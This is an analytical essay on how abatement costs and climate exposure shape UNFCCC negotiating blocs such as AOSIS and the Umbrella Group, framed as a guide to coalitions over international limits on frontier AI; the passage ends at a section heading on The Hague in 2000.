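# Climate negotiating blocs, the costs behind them, and the coalitions that limits on AI might produce

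## How costs and exposure are expected to sort countries

Governments negotiate on climate change under the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), a treaty signed in 1992 and in force since 1994. Its members, called parties, meet every year at a Conference of the Parties (COP). Most of the nearly 200 member states work through negotiating blocs, groups that coordinate their positions and often present them jointly.

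A common explanation of climate negotiating blocs is that states group by how much cutting emissions would cost them and how badly warming would hurt them. Four blocs offer a good test: the Alliance of Small Island States, the Umbrella Group (mostly rich countries outside the European Union), the least developed countries, and BASIC (Brazil, South Africa, India and China). An international limit on frontier AI, meaning a cap, conditional halt or moratorium on training or deploying the most capable AI systems, would probably also cost some states far more than others. If the explanation works for climate, it may therefore help predict which states would band together over such a limit.

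### The convention's lists and the Kyoto targets

The convention groups its members by their obligations. UNFCCC's *Parties & Observers* lists two groups in Annex I: the industrialised countries that in 1992 belonged to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich market economies, and countries that were then moving away from central planning, including Russia and the Baltic states. Annex II contains only the OECD members of Annex I, which must also help pay for emission cuts and adaptation in developing countries. Members outside Annex I are called non-Annex I parties.

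That last category includes both countries with low-lying coasts or frequent drought, which warming itself threatens, and countries that depend on fossil fuel exports, which have more to fear from what other governments do about warming. The Maldives and Saudi Arabia have good reasons to want opposite things, but they are on the same side of the convention's main dividing line.

The convention only encouraged industrialised countries to stabilise their emissions. The Kyoto Protocol, which governments adopted in 1997, set binding targets for 37 industrialised countries and the European Community, according to UNFCCC's *Kyoto Protocol*. Article 3 of the protocol required the Annex I parties to bring their combined emissions at least 5 per cent below 1990 levels over 2008 to 2012. Non-Annex I parties had no emission target.

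Treaty designers differentiate obligations in this way to share costs more fairly and so discourage free-riding, where a state benefits from other states' efforts but makes none itself. Castro and Kammerer (2021), in *Institutionalization of a cleavage*, argue that this can also backfire because a rigid divide may lead to stalemate. Earlier research had already found that the split into two groups deepened polarisation in the climate talks. Costs alone may therefore not fully explain the camps, since the lists that were supposed to describe them may have helped create them.

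### Blocs and treaty members

The UN's five regional groups matter mainly for committee elections. Countries bargain through other groups. UNFCCC's *Party Groupings* lists 16 of these, the newest being the landlocked developing countries, added in June 2025. The largest is the Group of 77 and China (G77 and China), which developing countries founded at a UN trade conference in 1964 and which had 135 members as of May 2014. It operates throughout the UN system, and the country chairing it often speaks for all the members. Those members include small islands, oil exporters, emerging economies and some of the world's poorest countries, so smaller groups within it also speak for themselves.

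Bloc memberships overlap a good deal. The Comoros, a poor island state off East Africa, belongs to the G77 and China, the African Group, the Arab Group, the least developed countries and the Alliance of Small Island States. Genovese, McAlexander and Urpelainen conjecture that groups of economically similar countries keep a common focus more easily, though shared vulnerability to warming may also help countries with different economies do so.

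Members of a negotiating bloc agree on what to ask for, but they need not all join the resulting treaty. The states that accept a treaty's obligations form a treaty coalition, which can differ from the bloc. UNFCCC's *Guide for Presiding Officers* (2017), the secretariat's handbook for the people who chair the talks, explains that a party to the convention that has not joined the Kyoto Protocol or the Paris Agreement of 2015 may attend that treaty's meetings as an observer, but only the treaty's own parties take decisions under it. For example, the secretariat lists the United States in the Umbrella Group alongside Japan, Norway and the United Kingdom, which are all parties to the Paris Agreement. The United States has been outside that agreement since 27 January 2026 and is due to leave the convention itself in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return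 at COP31* (2026).

### The consensus rule

Most comparable UN treaties let the parties vote if every effort at agreement fails. The climate convention does not, and Depledge (2024), in *The challenge of consensus decision-making in UN climate negotiations*, attributes this to deliberate obstruction. The draft rules of procedure for the first COP, held in Berlin in 1995, included a rule 42 that would have allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority as a last resort. Oil exporters, principally Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, insisted on consensus for all decisions of substance. American lobbyists with links to fossil fuel and car companies advised them. Donor countries complicated the dispute by demanding consensus on financial decisions, which developing countries wanted to put to a vote. Adopting the rules also required consensus, so nobody could outvote the holdouts. The parties have applied the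 draft rules ever since, except for rule 42.

Consensus in UN practice means that no party formally objects, so a government can put its reservations on record and still let a text pass. A three-quarters majority is enough to amend the convention, the Kyoto Protocol or the Paris Agreement, although a wholly new protocol requires consensus. In 2011, Papua New Guinea and Mexico tried to use the amendment route to introduce voting, but too few governments backed them.

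How well a veto works in practice depends on who objects and who chairs the meeting. At the Cancún COP in 2010, the conference's Mexican president, Patricia Espinosa, overruled Bolivia, saying that "one delegation does not have the right to veto". Two years later in Doha, the chair gavelled through an amendment to the Kyoto Protocol although Russia evidently wanted to speak. A large group of objectors, or one that includes a major power, would be much harder to ignore.

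### Two variables and four roles

The best-known account of how costs and exposure shape bargaining positions is *The interest-based explanation of international environmental policy* (1994), by the political scientists Detlef Sprinz and Tapani Vaahtoranta. The paper tries to explain why some governments support costly environmental rules and others resist them. It treats the state as a self-interested actor that weighs benefits against costs, and it reduces each to a single variable.

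The benefit variable is what they call ecological vulnerability, which for warming amounts to climate exposure, or how much damage a country can expect. The cost variable is abatement cost, which is what a country spends or forgoes to reduce its emissions. They express abatement cost as a share of national income, so that it measures relative effort, and they exclude damage from pollution. Each variable is either high or low, which gives four roles.

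Sprinz and Vaahtoranta (2002), in *National Self-interest*, later extended the scheme from negotiation to compliance, for states that sign a treaty and for states that stay out:

| Role | Climate exposure | Abatement cost | Rules it favours | Compliance if it signs | Compliance if it stays out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pusher | High | Low | Strictest | Full or better | Medium to full |
| Intermediate | High | High | In between | Medium | Low |
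| Bystander | Low | Low | In between | Medium | Low |
| Dragger | Low | High | Weakest | None to low | None |

A country's expected ambition depends on its ratio of benefit to cost. Pushers stand to gain the most per unit of effort and draggers the least. Intermediates and bystanders fall in between, and the theory does not rank them against each other. Intermediates badly want the problem solved but find the solution expensive, while bystanders could comply cheaply but have little reason to.

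The last two columns help explain why treaty coalitions can differ from blocs, and why a list of signatories is a poor guide to what each country wanted. A dragger may sign a treaty it has no intention of honouring, to extract resources from other members or to influence the next round of talks. A pusher may refuse to sign a treaty that its voters find too weak, and then carry out most of it anyway.

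The labels are relative, so a country counts as highly exposed by comparison with the others in the same negotiation. When countries differ little, the dividing line becomes arbitrary. A country's position also depends on how exposed it believes it is. West Germany changed its policy on acid rain in the early 1980s when Germans learned how much damage their own forests had suffered. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta suggested that China would favour emission cuts much more strongly if it came to see its low-lying coasts as more vulnerable to sea-level rise.

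Some critics wanted to drop exposure and explain everything by cost. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta replied that this would make it hard to explain why any country accepts an expensive remedy, which seems right. Other researchers wanted to add domestic politics, individual leaders and international pressure. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta claimed only a "first order assessment" of where countries are likely to stand, and did not deny that these other factors matter. Their own tests, on ozone and acid rain, gave mixed results.

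Countries can also change roles. As technology makes abatement cheaper, draggers and intermediates should come to support stricter rules than they first favoured. In the table, a dragger whose costs fall far enough becomes a bystander, and an intermediate becomes a pusher. For example, the 1994 article cites Richard Benedick, a historian of the ozone talks, as saying that West Germany announced a phase-out of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main ozone-depleting chemicals, after its government had concluded that substitutes were close to commercially feasible for nearly all uses. A country whose firms sell the cleaner technology has a further motive to support strict rules, because they enlarge the market for it.

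The other way to win a dragger's support is to offer a side payment, which can be money, technology or some other benefit for a state that the rule would otherwise leave worse off. Finland, worried about pollution from neighbouring Russian regions, was willing to pay for controls there. According to Sprinz and Vaahtoranta, side payments work best when the transfer is small relative to the donor's wealth and large relative to the recipient's.

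### A worked example

The following example uses invented numbers and countries. Suppose that four countries of equal size, one for each role, negotiate a common cut in emissions of q per cent. The cut brings each country a benefit of bq, where b is larger for more exposed countries. It costs each country cq²/2, where c is larger for countries with more expensive abatement. The square reflects the usual assumption that countries make the easiest reductions first, so each further one costs more.

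A country's net gain is then bq − cq²/2. Each additional percentage point of cuts brings the same benefit, b, but its cost, the marginal abatement cost, is cq, which rises as the cuts deepen. The country would prefer to cut until the two are equal, at q = b/c. Beyond that point its net gain shrinks, reaching zero at q = 2b/c, the largest cut it would accept over no agreement.

| Role | b | c | Preferred cut (%) | Largest acceptable cut (%) | Net gain at q = 5 | Net gain at q = 10 |
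|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pusher | 8 | 0.2 | 40 | 80 | 37.5 | 70 |
| Intermediate | 8 | 0.8 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Bystander | 2 | 0.2 | 10 | 20 | 7.5 | 10 |
| Dragger | 2 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 5 | 0 | −20 |

A cut of 10 per cent would pass by three to one under majority voting, but it fails under consensus because the dragger will not go above 5 per cent. The dragger would like 2.5 per cent, so the agreement ends up between 2.5 and 5 per cent, even though the pusher wants 40. Political scientists call this the law of the least ambitious program. *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* (Hovi and Sprinz 2006) takes the name from the work of Arild Underdal.

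The outcome is wasteful because the four countries together would gain 100 at 10 per cent, more than at any other common cut, compared with 75 at 5 per cent. The dragger needs 20 to be no worse off at 10 per cent. The pusher gains 70 there instead of 37.5, so it could hand over 20 and still come out ahead. But the pusher's gain is avoided damage, such as floods prevented decades from now, which doesn't provide money for the payment. A poor and highly exposed country may therefore be unable to pay, even when it has good reason to.

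Cheaper technology would have the same effect without a transfer. If the dragger's c fell from 0.8 to 0.4, its largest acceptable cut would double to 10 per cent and the better agreement would pass. If c fell to 0.2, the country would be a bystander.

The example leaves out the possibility that a pusher will block a weak agreement. In it, the pusher gains from any small cut and would never block one. But in November 2026 the COP31 summit in Antalya ended without an overarching agreement after the European Union, Panama, the Marshall Islands and others objected to the final text, according to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026). The draft did not mention fossil fuels, although the parties had agreed in Dubai three years earlier to move away from them. According to Down To Earth's *COP31 ends with no major deal*, the EU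 feared that the text would backtrack on earlier pledges and rejected the idea that consensus alone could justify a weak result.

One limit that Hovi and Sprinz put on the law is that the alternative to a new agreement is often an existing one, rather than a world in which every state does as it likes. A pusher can therefore lose by accepting a new text weaker than the one it already has. Requiring consensus makes existing agreements hard to weaken or strengthen. It also makes the requirement itself hard to change. Chris Bowen, the Australian minister who co-chaired the summit, complained in National Herald's *COP31 deadlock renews calls to reform UN climate summit decision-making* that "you also need consensus to change consensus", while Panama had asked for a path to simple majority voting.

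### Why the cost depends on the rule

The dragger's high cost depends as much on the proposal as on its economy, since all four countries had to cut by the same percentage. The 1994 definition already allows for this, because it ties abatement costs to the spending that goes with a particular government position. A country's cost position, meaning what a proposed rule would cost it compared with what it would gain, is more useful for predicting votes.

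If the dragger in the invented example is exempt, as the non-Annex I parties were under the Kyoto Protocol, only the other three countries cut by 10 per cent. If each country has a quarter of total emissions, everyone's benefit falls by a quarter, but the dragger now pays nothing and gains 15. It therefore supports the 10 per cent cut, though its economy and exposure have not changed. The pusher gains 50, the intermediate 20 and the bystander 5, so all four prefer this treaty to none.

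However, they don't all prefer it to the alternatives. The intermediate would have gained 30 from a common cut of 5 per cent, and may well object to carrying a heavy burden while the dragger carries none. This objection gets stronger as the exempt country's share of emissions grows. If the dragger accounted for half of all emissions, the benefits from the other three countries' cuts would fall by half, and the intermediate and the bystander would gain nothing. Countries may then oppose renewing the treaty mainly because of the exemption that made it possible.

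Rules about where the cuts take place also matter. At a common cut of 10 per cent, the last percentage point costs the dragger 8 and the pusher 2. If the treaty lets the dragger meet part of its target by paying for reductions abroad, as the Kyoto Protocol's flexibility mechanisms allowed, the cheapest way to deliver the same total is for the pusher to cut 16 per cent and the dragger 4. This lowers their combined cost from 50 to 32. The dragger buys the remaining 6 points at 3.2 each, and its loss shrinks from 20 to 5.6. Such a government might fight harder over the accounting rules than over the headline target.

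Even a country exempt from a target can face costs. Oil exporters had no targets under the Kyoto Protocol, but other countries' emissions cuts could still reduce their oil income. Before the Berlin COP, the Alliance of Small Island States and Germany had each proposed a draft protocol with binding targets for developed countries. According to the contemporary account that Depledge cites, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait fought for the consensus rule to keep their power to block any strong agreement of that kind.

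## The Alliance of Small Island States: high exposure and almost no emissions

The Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS) should fit the cost-and-exposure explanation better than any other bloc, because its members emit very little and stand to lose a great deal from climate change. The alliance was formed in 1990, the year governments at the Second World Climate Conference in Geneva prepared the ground for a climate treaty. *AOSIS in the UNFCCC negotiations* (Betzold, Castro and Weiler, 2012) counts 24 founders from all the UN's regions, led by the Maldives, Vanuatu and Trinidad and Tobago.

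AOSIS's *About Us* page now lists 39 members: 16 in the Caribbean, 14 in the Pacific and 9 around Africa, the Indian Ocean and the South China Sea. Belize, Guinea-Bissau, Guyana and Suriname are mainly or wholly on the mainland but belong because of their low-lying coasts. Wilkinson and Gmeiner (2025), in *Why small, climate-vulnerable island states punch well above their weight*, note that the alliance has no formal charter, fixed budget or permanent secretariat. Members agree on common positions by consultation, and the country holding the chair usually submits them on everyone's behalf. Without a charter, the alliance has no formal way to make members follow those positions.

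### What strict rules cost the islands

Together the members account for less than 1 per cent each of the world's emissions, land, population and GDP, on the 2005 and 2009 figures that Betzold and colleagues use. Even if all of them stopped emitting, warming would barely slow, so their safety depends almost entirely on what other countries do.

The expected damage varies among members. Tuvalu, Kiribati and the Maldives consist entirely of low-lying atolls and have to worry about their survival as states, while Belize and Cuba face serious coastal damage but may be able to adapt. A single storm can destroy more than a small economy produces in a year. After Hurricane Maria in 2017, Dominica's government put damage and losses at 226 per cent of the previous year's GDP.

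It is less clear whether the islands also have low abatement costs. Most of them import nearly all the oil they burn, which makes replacing it attractive, but their indebted governments struggle to raise the upfront money for solar plants and batteries. Abatement could therefore take a large share of a small island's national income, which would make many members intermediates rather than pushers.

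The Kyoto Protocol made this largely irrelevant. All the alliance's members were non-Annex I parties, exempt from its emissions limits, so strict limits on industrialised countries protected them at little cost to themselves. In the worked example, an exemption removes the cost term, so the exempt country gains from every further cut that others make.

Fuel for ships and aircraft is an exception, since islands depend on both for imports and tourists. An internal AOSIS report in 2005 acknowledged that the topic was awkward because some members had shipping registries or wholly or partly owned airlines. It suggested that a scheme could cut these emissions without harming the islands, and proposed a discussion group to work one out.

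The islands' low emissions also weaken their bargaining position, because they have almost no cuts to trade. China or the United States can offer to cut its emissions in return for something, or threaten not to.

### The 1994 draft protocol

The alliance's first big proposal after the convention closely reflected the costs its members faced. In September 1994, Trinidad and Tobago's ambassador to the UN, Annette des Iles, sent the secretariat a complete draft protocol on the members' behalf. The draft, published in UNFCCC's *Matters Relating to Commitments* (1994), would have required each Annex I party to cut its carbon dioxide emissions by at least 20 per cent from 1990 levels by 2005, with targets for methane, nitrous oxide and fluorocarbons to follow. Developing countries would have had no targets unless they volunteered, and Annex I parties would have had to transfer clean technology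 to them on fair and favourable terms.

The Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on UN environmental talks, traced the 20 per cent figure to the "Toronto target", which a conference of scientists and officials had recommended in 1988. The islands could therefore present their central demand as existing expert advice.

The islands' draft protocol would have entered into force after ratification by any 30 countries. The alliance could have supplied most of these itself, although without industralised members the protocol would have bound no country to a target. The Kyoto Protocol was later made harder to bring into force, because it required ratification by industrialised countries that together produced at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide. The islands' draft also allowed a two-thirds majority to adopt amendments if consensus failed, so a few oil exporters could not have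 blocked them.

Under the convention, parties must receive the text of a proposed protocol at least six months before the session that is to adopt it. The secretariat sent out the alliance's draft on 21 September 1994, six months and one week before the Berlin COP opened.

Governments did not adopt the draft in Berlin, but they agreed to negotiate new commitments for industrialised countries, which led to the Kyoto Protocol. The protocol set a combined cut of at least 5 per cent, a quarter of what the islands had asked for and due several years later, although it covered several gases rather than carbon dioxide alone. The islands did get the structure they wanted, with binding, dated targets for industrialised countries and none for themselves. Other developing countries wanted the same exemption, so the draft deserves only part of the credit.

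### How the islands gained influence

Early studies credited the alliance with great influence, for reasons that Betzold and colleagues review. The islands' extreme exposure gave them moral leverage, and the best available science supported their case. Stressing that warming would harm every country also helped them win allies in the European Union and among the more ambitious members of the G77 and China. Some of the praise came from the alliance's own former negotiators, who called the convention a "singular triumph" for it and may have overstated its success.

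Pooling work was at least as important. Many island delegations had only one or two people, too few to follow all the parallel meetings at a COP. As a group, they could prepare early and propose text before others had settled their positions. In June 1991, a year before governments signed the convention, Vanuatu submitted a proposal on elements for it, according to a document list kept by AOSIS. Article 4.8 of the convention names small island countries first among those whose needs deserve particular attention, and according to E-International Relations, the alliance's advocacy was essential to that wording.

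The islands also won a seat on the COP Bureau, the committee that helps the president run the conference. Until then, only the UN's five regional groups had held seats. The islands later gained seats on the boards of the Adaptation Fund and the Green Climate Fund, which help developing countries pay for climate measures.

Much of the alliance's technical skill came from outside. Lawyers at the Foundation for International Environmental Law and Development, a London organisation, advised it from its early years. Ian Fry, an Australian who had worked for Greenpeace, was Tuvalu's chief negotiator for a long time. Betzold and colleagues observe that the most active members tend to bring in skilled outsiders. How often a country speaks in the talks is therefore an imperfect guide to how much it has at stake.

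The alliance's best-known demand is a limit of 1.5°C on global warming. Before the Copenhagen summit in December 2009, many larger countries were working with a limit of 2°C. The alliance proposed keeping warming "well below" 1.5°C, according to Jamaica Observer's *Small islands present proposal for Copenhagen outcome* (2009). It also asked for global emissions to peak by 2015 and fall to at least 85 per cent below 1990 levels by 2050. It wanted greenhouse gas concentrations well below 350 parts per million, a level that carbon dioxide alone had already passed. Tuvalu submitted its own protocol proposal.

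A temperature limit suited the islands well because it expressed their exposure as a number against which anyone could measure other countries' pledges, without specifying who had to make the cuts. The Paris Agreement later committed its parties to pursue efforts towards 1.5°C, and Wilkinson and Gmeiner credit the alliance with helping to shape that goal. But a UN report in October 2026 found the world already on course to exceed the limit, according to Business Standard's *COP31* (2026). The islands have had much more success getting their demands into treaties than getting large emitters to act on them.

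### A test of the alliance's unity

As the climate agenda grew, the members had more subjects on which they might disagree but also more to trade, since one could give way on forests in return for support on shipping. Betzold and colleagues tried to find out which effect was stronger. They coded 176 written submissions by the alliance and its members since 1995, counted statements in reports of the open negotiating sessions between late 2007 and the end of 2009, examined the make-up of national delegations and drew on interviews with negotiators.

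The alliance's members shifted sharply from making submissions as a group to making them individually. The table shows the percentage of references to each topic that came from submissions in the alliance's name.

| Topic | 1995–2000 | 2001–2005 | 2006–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting emissions | 71 | 72 | 19 |
| Adapting to warming | 89 | 64 | 43 |

Between the second and third periods, the number of members that submitted their own views rose from 4 to 23 on cutting emissions and from 7 to 19 on adaptation. Taken alone, these figures suggest that the alliance was breaking up.

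The content of the submissions suggests otherwise. In the last period, the alliance wanted developed countries to cut their combined emissions by at least 40 per cent by 2020. Most individual submissions repeated this demand, and the Maldives asked for 45 per cent. Some members proposed ideas that the rest later adopted, such as Tuvalu's proposal that a levy that helped fund adaptation should cover more of the Kyoto Protocol's carbon trading. A falling share of group references can simply mean that more members have learned to write submissions.

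Members of the alliance disagreed over forests. In 2005, Papua New Guinea and Costa Rica proposed rewarding developing countries for reducing deforestation, an idea that became known as REDD. Papua New Guinea, Guyana, Suriname, Belize and four other members wanted to sell the resulting emission reductions on carbon markets. Tuvalu opposed this and proposed a scheme outside the markets. Buyers could use the credits in place of cuts at home, which is a bad deal for an atoll with little forest to protect. The alliance never made a joint submission on REDD, and from 2009 it made none on the wider rules for land use and forestry either.

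This pattern fits an explanation based on interests. The members agreed on cuts that others would make and that would protect them all, but disagreed when a rule would bring income to some of them. The two variables do not account for that income. A forested country may back a weaker carbon market rule because it has credits to sell, even if it is highly exposed to warming and has no target of its own.

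The study relies on public documents and open sessions, so it cannot show what members said in private. Disagreements are also hard to tell from a division of labour. A Samoan negotiator explained in an interview that low-lying Tuvalu attracted more attention than Samoa did, so the best thing Samoa could do was give it space. Betzold and colleagues conclude that the alliance was still cohesive, which seems fair for emission targets and adaptation, but less so for forests.

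### Singapore, Guyana and Trinidad and Tobago

Singapore's membership is harder to explain by shared interests. It is rich, uses a lot of energy, and has an economy that depends on a large port. Of the five members with the biggest delegations, it was the only one to send energy officials. At talks in Bangkok in October 2009, Singapore joined countries outside the alliance in proposing that the UN's aviation and shipping agencies take the lead on emissions from those sectors. Its fellow members Tuvalu and Micronesia wanted the climate convention to guide the rules.

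Singapore is low-lying, so it has a reason to want other countries to cut their emissions, although it can afford better sea defences than most members of the alliance. The convention left Singapore out of Annex I, so it was as exempt from Kyoto targets as Tuvalu and could support deep cuts by Annex I countries without accepting any itself. Singapore would probably have been much less comfortable in an alliance that demanded equal percentage cuts from everyone.

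Exemption offers Guyana less protection. When it was already a member of the alliance, its main interest in the talks was its forests, but since 2019 it has also produced oil from large offshore fields. Most Guyanese live on a coastal plain that lies partly below high-tide level, so the country is still highly exposed, which gives it interests in common with the other members. But it could now lose oil income from a phase-out of fossil fuels, so the costs it would face under such a rule have become more like Saudi Arabia's.

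Trinidad and Tobago shows that an oil exporter can push for strict rules. It had been producing oil for decades when it helped found the alliance, and it later submitted the 1994 draft. The two variables explain the alliance's main demands well, but they would not have predicted that Trinidad and Tobago would be the country to present them. Regional ties and the advantages of belonging to a recognised group may help explain its role.

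### From the COPs to the courts

The consensus rule limits what the islands can achieve at a COP, so some of them have sought action outside the COPs. In 2019, law students in the Pacific began a campaign to ask the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, what international law requires of states on climate change. Vanuatu's government took up the idea, and in March 2023 the UN General Assembly requested an advisory opinion from the court. No country called for a vote, but a few objectors could not have stopped the request, because the Assembly can make one by majority vote.

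In its opinion of 23 July 2025, the court found that states have duties to protect the climate under both the climate treaties and customary international law, which also applies to states outside those treaties. States must use due diligence to prevent significant harm, and a state's failure to control emissions, including those from fossil fuel production, may be unlawful. A state that breaches its duties may owe reparation if the injured party shows a sufficiently direct link between the breach and the damage. The court also treated 1.5°C as the Paris Agreement's primary temperature goal, and said that a state that lost its territory to the sea would not necessarily cease to exist.

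The court's advisory opinion is not binding, and it is still hard to prove that one country's emissions caused a particular loss. But the opinion gives the islands a legal argument as well as a moral one, and it does not depend on the major emitters' consent. Down To Earth reported that at COP30 in Belém in November 2025, Palau's minister Steven Victor, speaking for the alliance, tied its demands to the obligations the court had affirmed.

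### The 2025 and 2026 summits

Ilana Seid, Palau's ambassador to the UN and the alliance's chair, warned before COP30 that the islands would not join a consensus that "co-signs their destruction". The alliance wanted an annual process for responding to the gap between national climate plans and the 1.5°C limit. It did not get one, but it accepted the result as "imperfect, but necessary for progress" (AOSIS, *COP30 Concludes with Essential Progress to Limit Climate Action*, 2025).

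Earlier summits had gone much the same way. At COP28 in Dubai, the alliance's chair said that the islands would not sign their "death certificate". The presidency then adopted the final text while island delegates were out of the room, according to The Conversation's *How COP28 failed the world's small islands*. At COP29 in Baku, negotiators from the islands and the least developed countries walked out of a meeting, but the alliance later joined the consensus. The islands' threats to block a deal are hard to believe because they need the money, and need the talks to continue, more than anyone else.

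In Antalya in 2026, the islands objected alongside countries that the presidency could hardly overrule. The nearly 40 objectors included Vanuatu, Belize, the Marshall Islands, the EU, the United Kingdom and Canada, according to Global Voices' *COP 31 was a flop* (2026). In a closing statement reported in ABC Color's *Pequeños Estados insulares expresan decepción con la COP31* (2026), the alliance said many of its members could not support a text with no urgent route back below 1.5°C. The alliance wanted clearer language on six points, including the move away from fossil fuels, a process for tripling adaptation finance by 2035 and recognition of the ICJ's opinion.

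Alliance members lobbied the COP 31 presidency on opposing sides, according to Chatterjee and Kung (2026) in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*. Some joined the EU, under the banner of the High Ambition Coalition, in demanding a roadmap away from fossil fuels. Others joined oil exporters and large developing countries in asking the presidency to leave out anything that lacked consensus. The account relies on unnamed sources and is hostile to the EU, so it is weak evidence of how the members divided.

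Such a split would make sense, because blocking the text also put at risk its commitment to triple adaptation finance. The alliance asked governments to save that commitment and deliver results before the end of 2027. An island that puts emission cuts first could reasonably reject the whole package, while one that urgently needs sea walls might have preferred to take the money.

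## The Umbrella Group: rich countries that wanted cheaper ways to comply

The small islands could demand deep cuts from others because the Kyoto Protocol set no targets for them. The Umbrella Group consisted mostly of industrialised countries outside the European Union that had binding targets of their own. After 1997 they pressed for rules that would make those targets cheaper to meet, mainly by letting them pay for reductions abroad and count the carbon their forests absorbed.

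### From JUSSCANNZ to the Umbrella Group

During the Kyoto negotiations, rich countries outside the EU coordinated as JUSSCANNZ, short for Japan, the United States, Switzerland, Canada, Australia, Norway and New Zealand. *Tracing the Origins of the Kyoto Protocol* (Depledge, 2000), a history written for the UNFCCC secretariat, describes it as a loose coalition centred on those seven. The UNFCCC says the Umbrella Group formed after governments adopted the protocol.

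Beat Nobs, who led the Swiss delegation from 1997 to 2005, suggests an earlier date. In a chapter of IISD's *20 Years of the Environmental Integrity Group in Global Climate Governance* (2022), he says that Switzerland could have joined the Umbrella Group at the COPs of 1995 or 1996. It did not, partly because its positions differed from those of most members and partly because some of the delegates disliked each other. Nobs was writing more than 20 years later and probably used the newer name for JUSSCANNZ, so the secretariat's date is the better one. He also remembers Switzerland as belonging to no group, although one of the letters in JUSSCANNZ stands for Switzerland, so the older coalition must have been very loose.

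Being outside a group was a disadvantage. At the Buenos Aires COP in 1998, UN security staff removed Nobs from a room reserved for major countries and the groups' representatives. In September 2000, Switzerland founded the Environmental Integrity Group with Mexico and South Korea. The three had already worked together in UN talks on genetically modified organisms, in a "Compromise Group" that also included Norway, Japan and later New Zealand. Norway, Japan and New Zealand stayed in the Umbrella Group for climate talks. They evidently chose their partners by subject, as one would expect if interests determined the groups.

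The Umbrella Group has never had a formal membership list, according to Tidal Influence Media's *ClimGloss* (2009), a glossary drawn mainly from the secretariat's own. Its usual members then were Australia, Canada, Iceland, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, Russia, Ukraine and the United States. Compared with JUSSCANNZ, it had lost Switzerland and gained Iceland, Russia and Ukraine.

### Estimates of what the Kyoto targets would cost

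The protocol set different targets for different countries. Most of Western Europe had to cut its emissions by 8 per cent from 1990 levels, the United States by 7, and Japan and Canada by 6. New Zealand, Russia and Ukraine could emit as much as in 1990, Norway 1 per cent more, Australia 8 per cent more and Iceland 10 per cent more.

The best comparison of the likely costs came from the Energy Modeling Forum at Stanford University. *Introduction and Overview* (Weyant and Hill, 1999) summarises its results. Thirteen teams, about half based in the United States, ran the same scenarios through their own models. Each model calculated the carbon tax that would bring a region's emissions down to its target by 2010. That tax equals the marginal abatement cost, because firms keep cutting emissions until cutting one more tonne would cost more than the tax.

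The table gives the medians of the individual model results in *Working Group III*, part of a 2001 assessment by the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel. Marginal costs are in 1990 US dollars per tonne of carbon. Between 6 and 11 of the models covered each region.

| Region | Marginal cost without trading: median (range) | GDP loss in 2010 without trading (%) | With trading among Annex I countries (%) | With global trading (%) |
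|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 188 (76–410) | 1.42 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| Western Europe | 218 (20–966) | 0.88 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| Japan | 357 (97–1,074) | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Canada, Australia and New Zealand | 201 (46–425) | 1.83 | 0.63 | 0.32 |

With trading, all the regions face the same marginal cost, because countries buy and sell allowances until no cheaper reduction is left. The median price was $70 when only Annex I countries traded and about $25 when the whole world did.

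The marginal cost of cutting emissions does not separate the Umbrella Group from the EU. Japan's marginal cost was the highest, but seven of the ten models that covered both Western Europe and the United States put the European cost above the American one. A group based on high marginal cost would have included the EU before the United States.

Sprinz and Vaahtoranta measure abatement cost as a share of national income, and their theory fits that measure better. All six models that covered both regions projected that Canada, Australia and New Zealand would lose a larger share of GDP than Western Europe, and five out of seven projected that the United States would lose more. This is because total cost also depends on how many tonnes a country has to cut. Most models projected American emissions about 30 per cent above their 1990 level by 2010, so getting to 7 per cent below it meant cutting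 more than a quarter of the projected total. Japan was the exception. Its last tonne was expensive to cut, but it had fewer tonnes to cut for the size of its economy, and its median loss was the smallest in the table.

These figures are rough. The highest estimate of Japan's marginal cost is 11 times the lowest. Even within the US government, the president's economic advisers expected a marginal cost of $154 without trading, while the Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics agency, expected $251. The main scenarios also left out forests and every gas except carbon dioxide. Weyant and Hill add that the teams modeled global trading only as a benchmark, and that hardly any of them thought it was a realistic outcome of the talks.

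The finding that trading reduces losses is much firmer. In nearly every model, every region lost less GDP when Annex I countries could trade, and Western Europe's median loss fell by more than half. The EU still spent the next three years trying to limit trading, so its own abatement costs cannot explain its position.

### Why Russia and Ukraine joined

The economies of Russia and Ukraine had shrunk so much since 1990 that both countries expected to meet their targets without effort and have allowances left over to sell. Japan, Canada and the United States expected to buy allowances. The members therefore shared an interest in a large, lightly regulated market, although their costs of complying were very different.

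This arrangement was taking shape within a year of Kyoto. India Environment Portal's *Road to Buenos Aires* describes an American plan for the countries of the Pacific Rim to meet their targets jointly, mainly with Russia's unused allowances. In return, Russia would receive environmental technical assistance from Japan and the United States. Russia, Australia and New Zealand supported the idea. Buyers outside Europe, such as Japan and Canada, had a particular reason to like such a scheme, because they would have faced less competition for Russia's allowances without European bidders. Weyant and Hill report that the EU's costs would have risen if it had traded only within its own borders, because Russia and the United States had cheaper reductions available.

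A limit on purchases would force buyers to make more expensive cuts at home and, by reducing demand, lower the price that sellers received. Japan, as a buyer, and Russia, as a seller, could therefore oppose the EU's proposed limit together.

They had less in common on price. The United States wanted developing countries to accept commitments too, a demand the group was still making in 2009. If that brought developing countries into the market as sellers, the price would fall. On the forum's medians, moving from Annex I to global trading would have cut Russia's income per tonne by almost two-thirds. In *Reinventing the Climate Negotiations*, a paper for a Brussels think tank, Egenhofer and Cornillie (2001) saw this as an opening for the EU. They cited estimates that Russia might supply up to half of what the buying countries needed, and argued that it would not want to lose that dominance.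 They advised the EU to stop courting the United States and build an alliance with Russia and the developing countries instead.

### The Hague, November 2000

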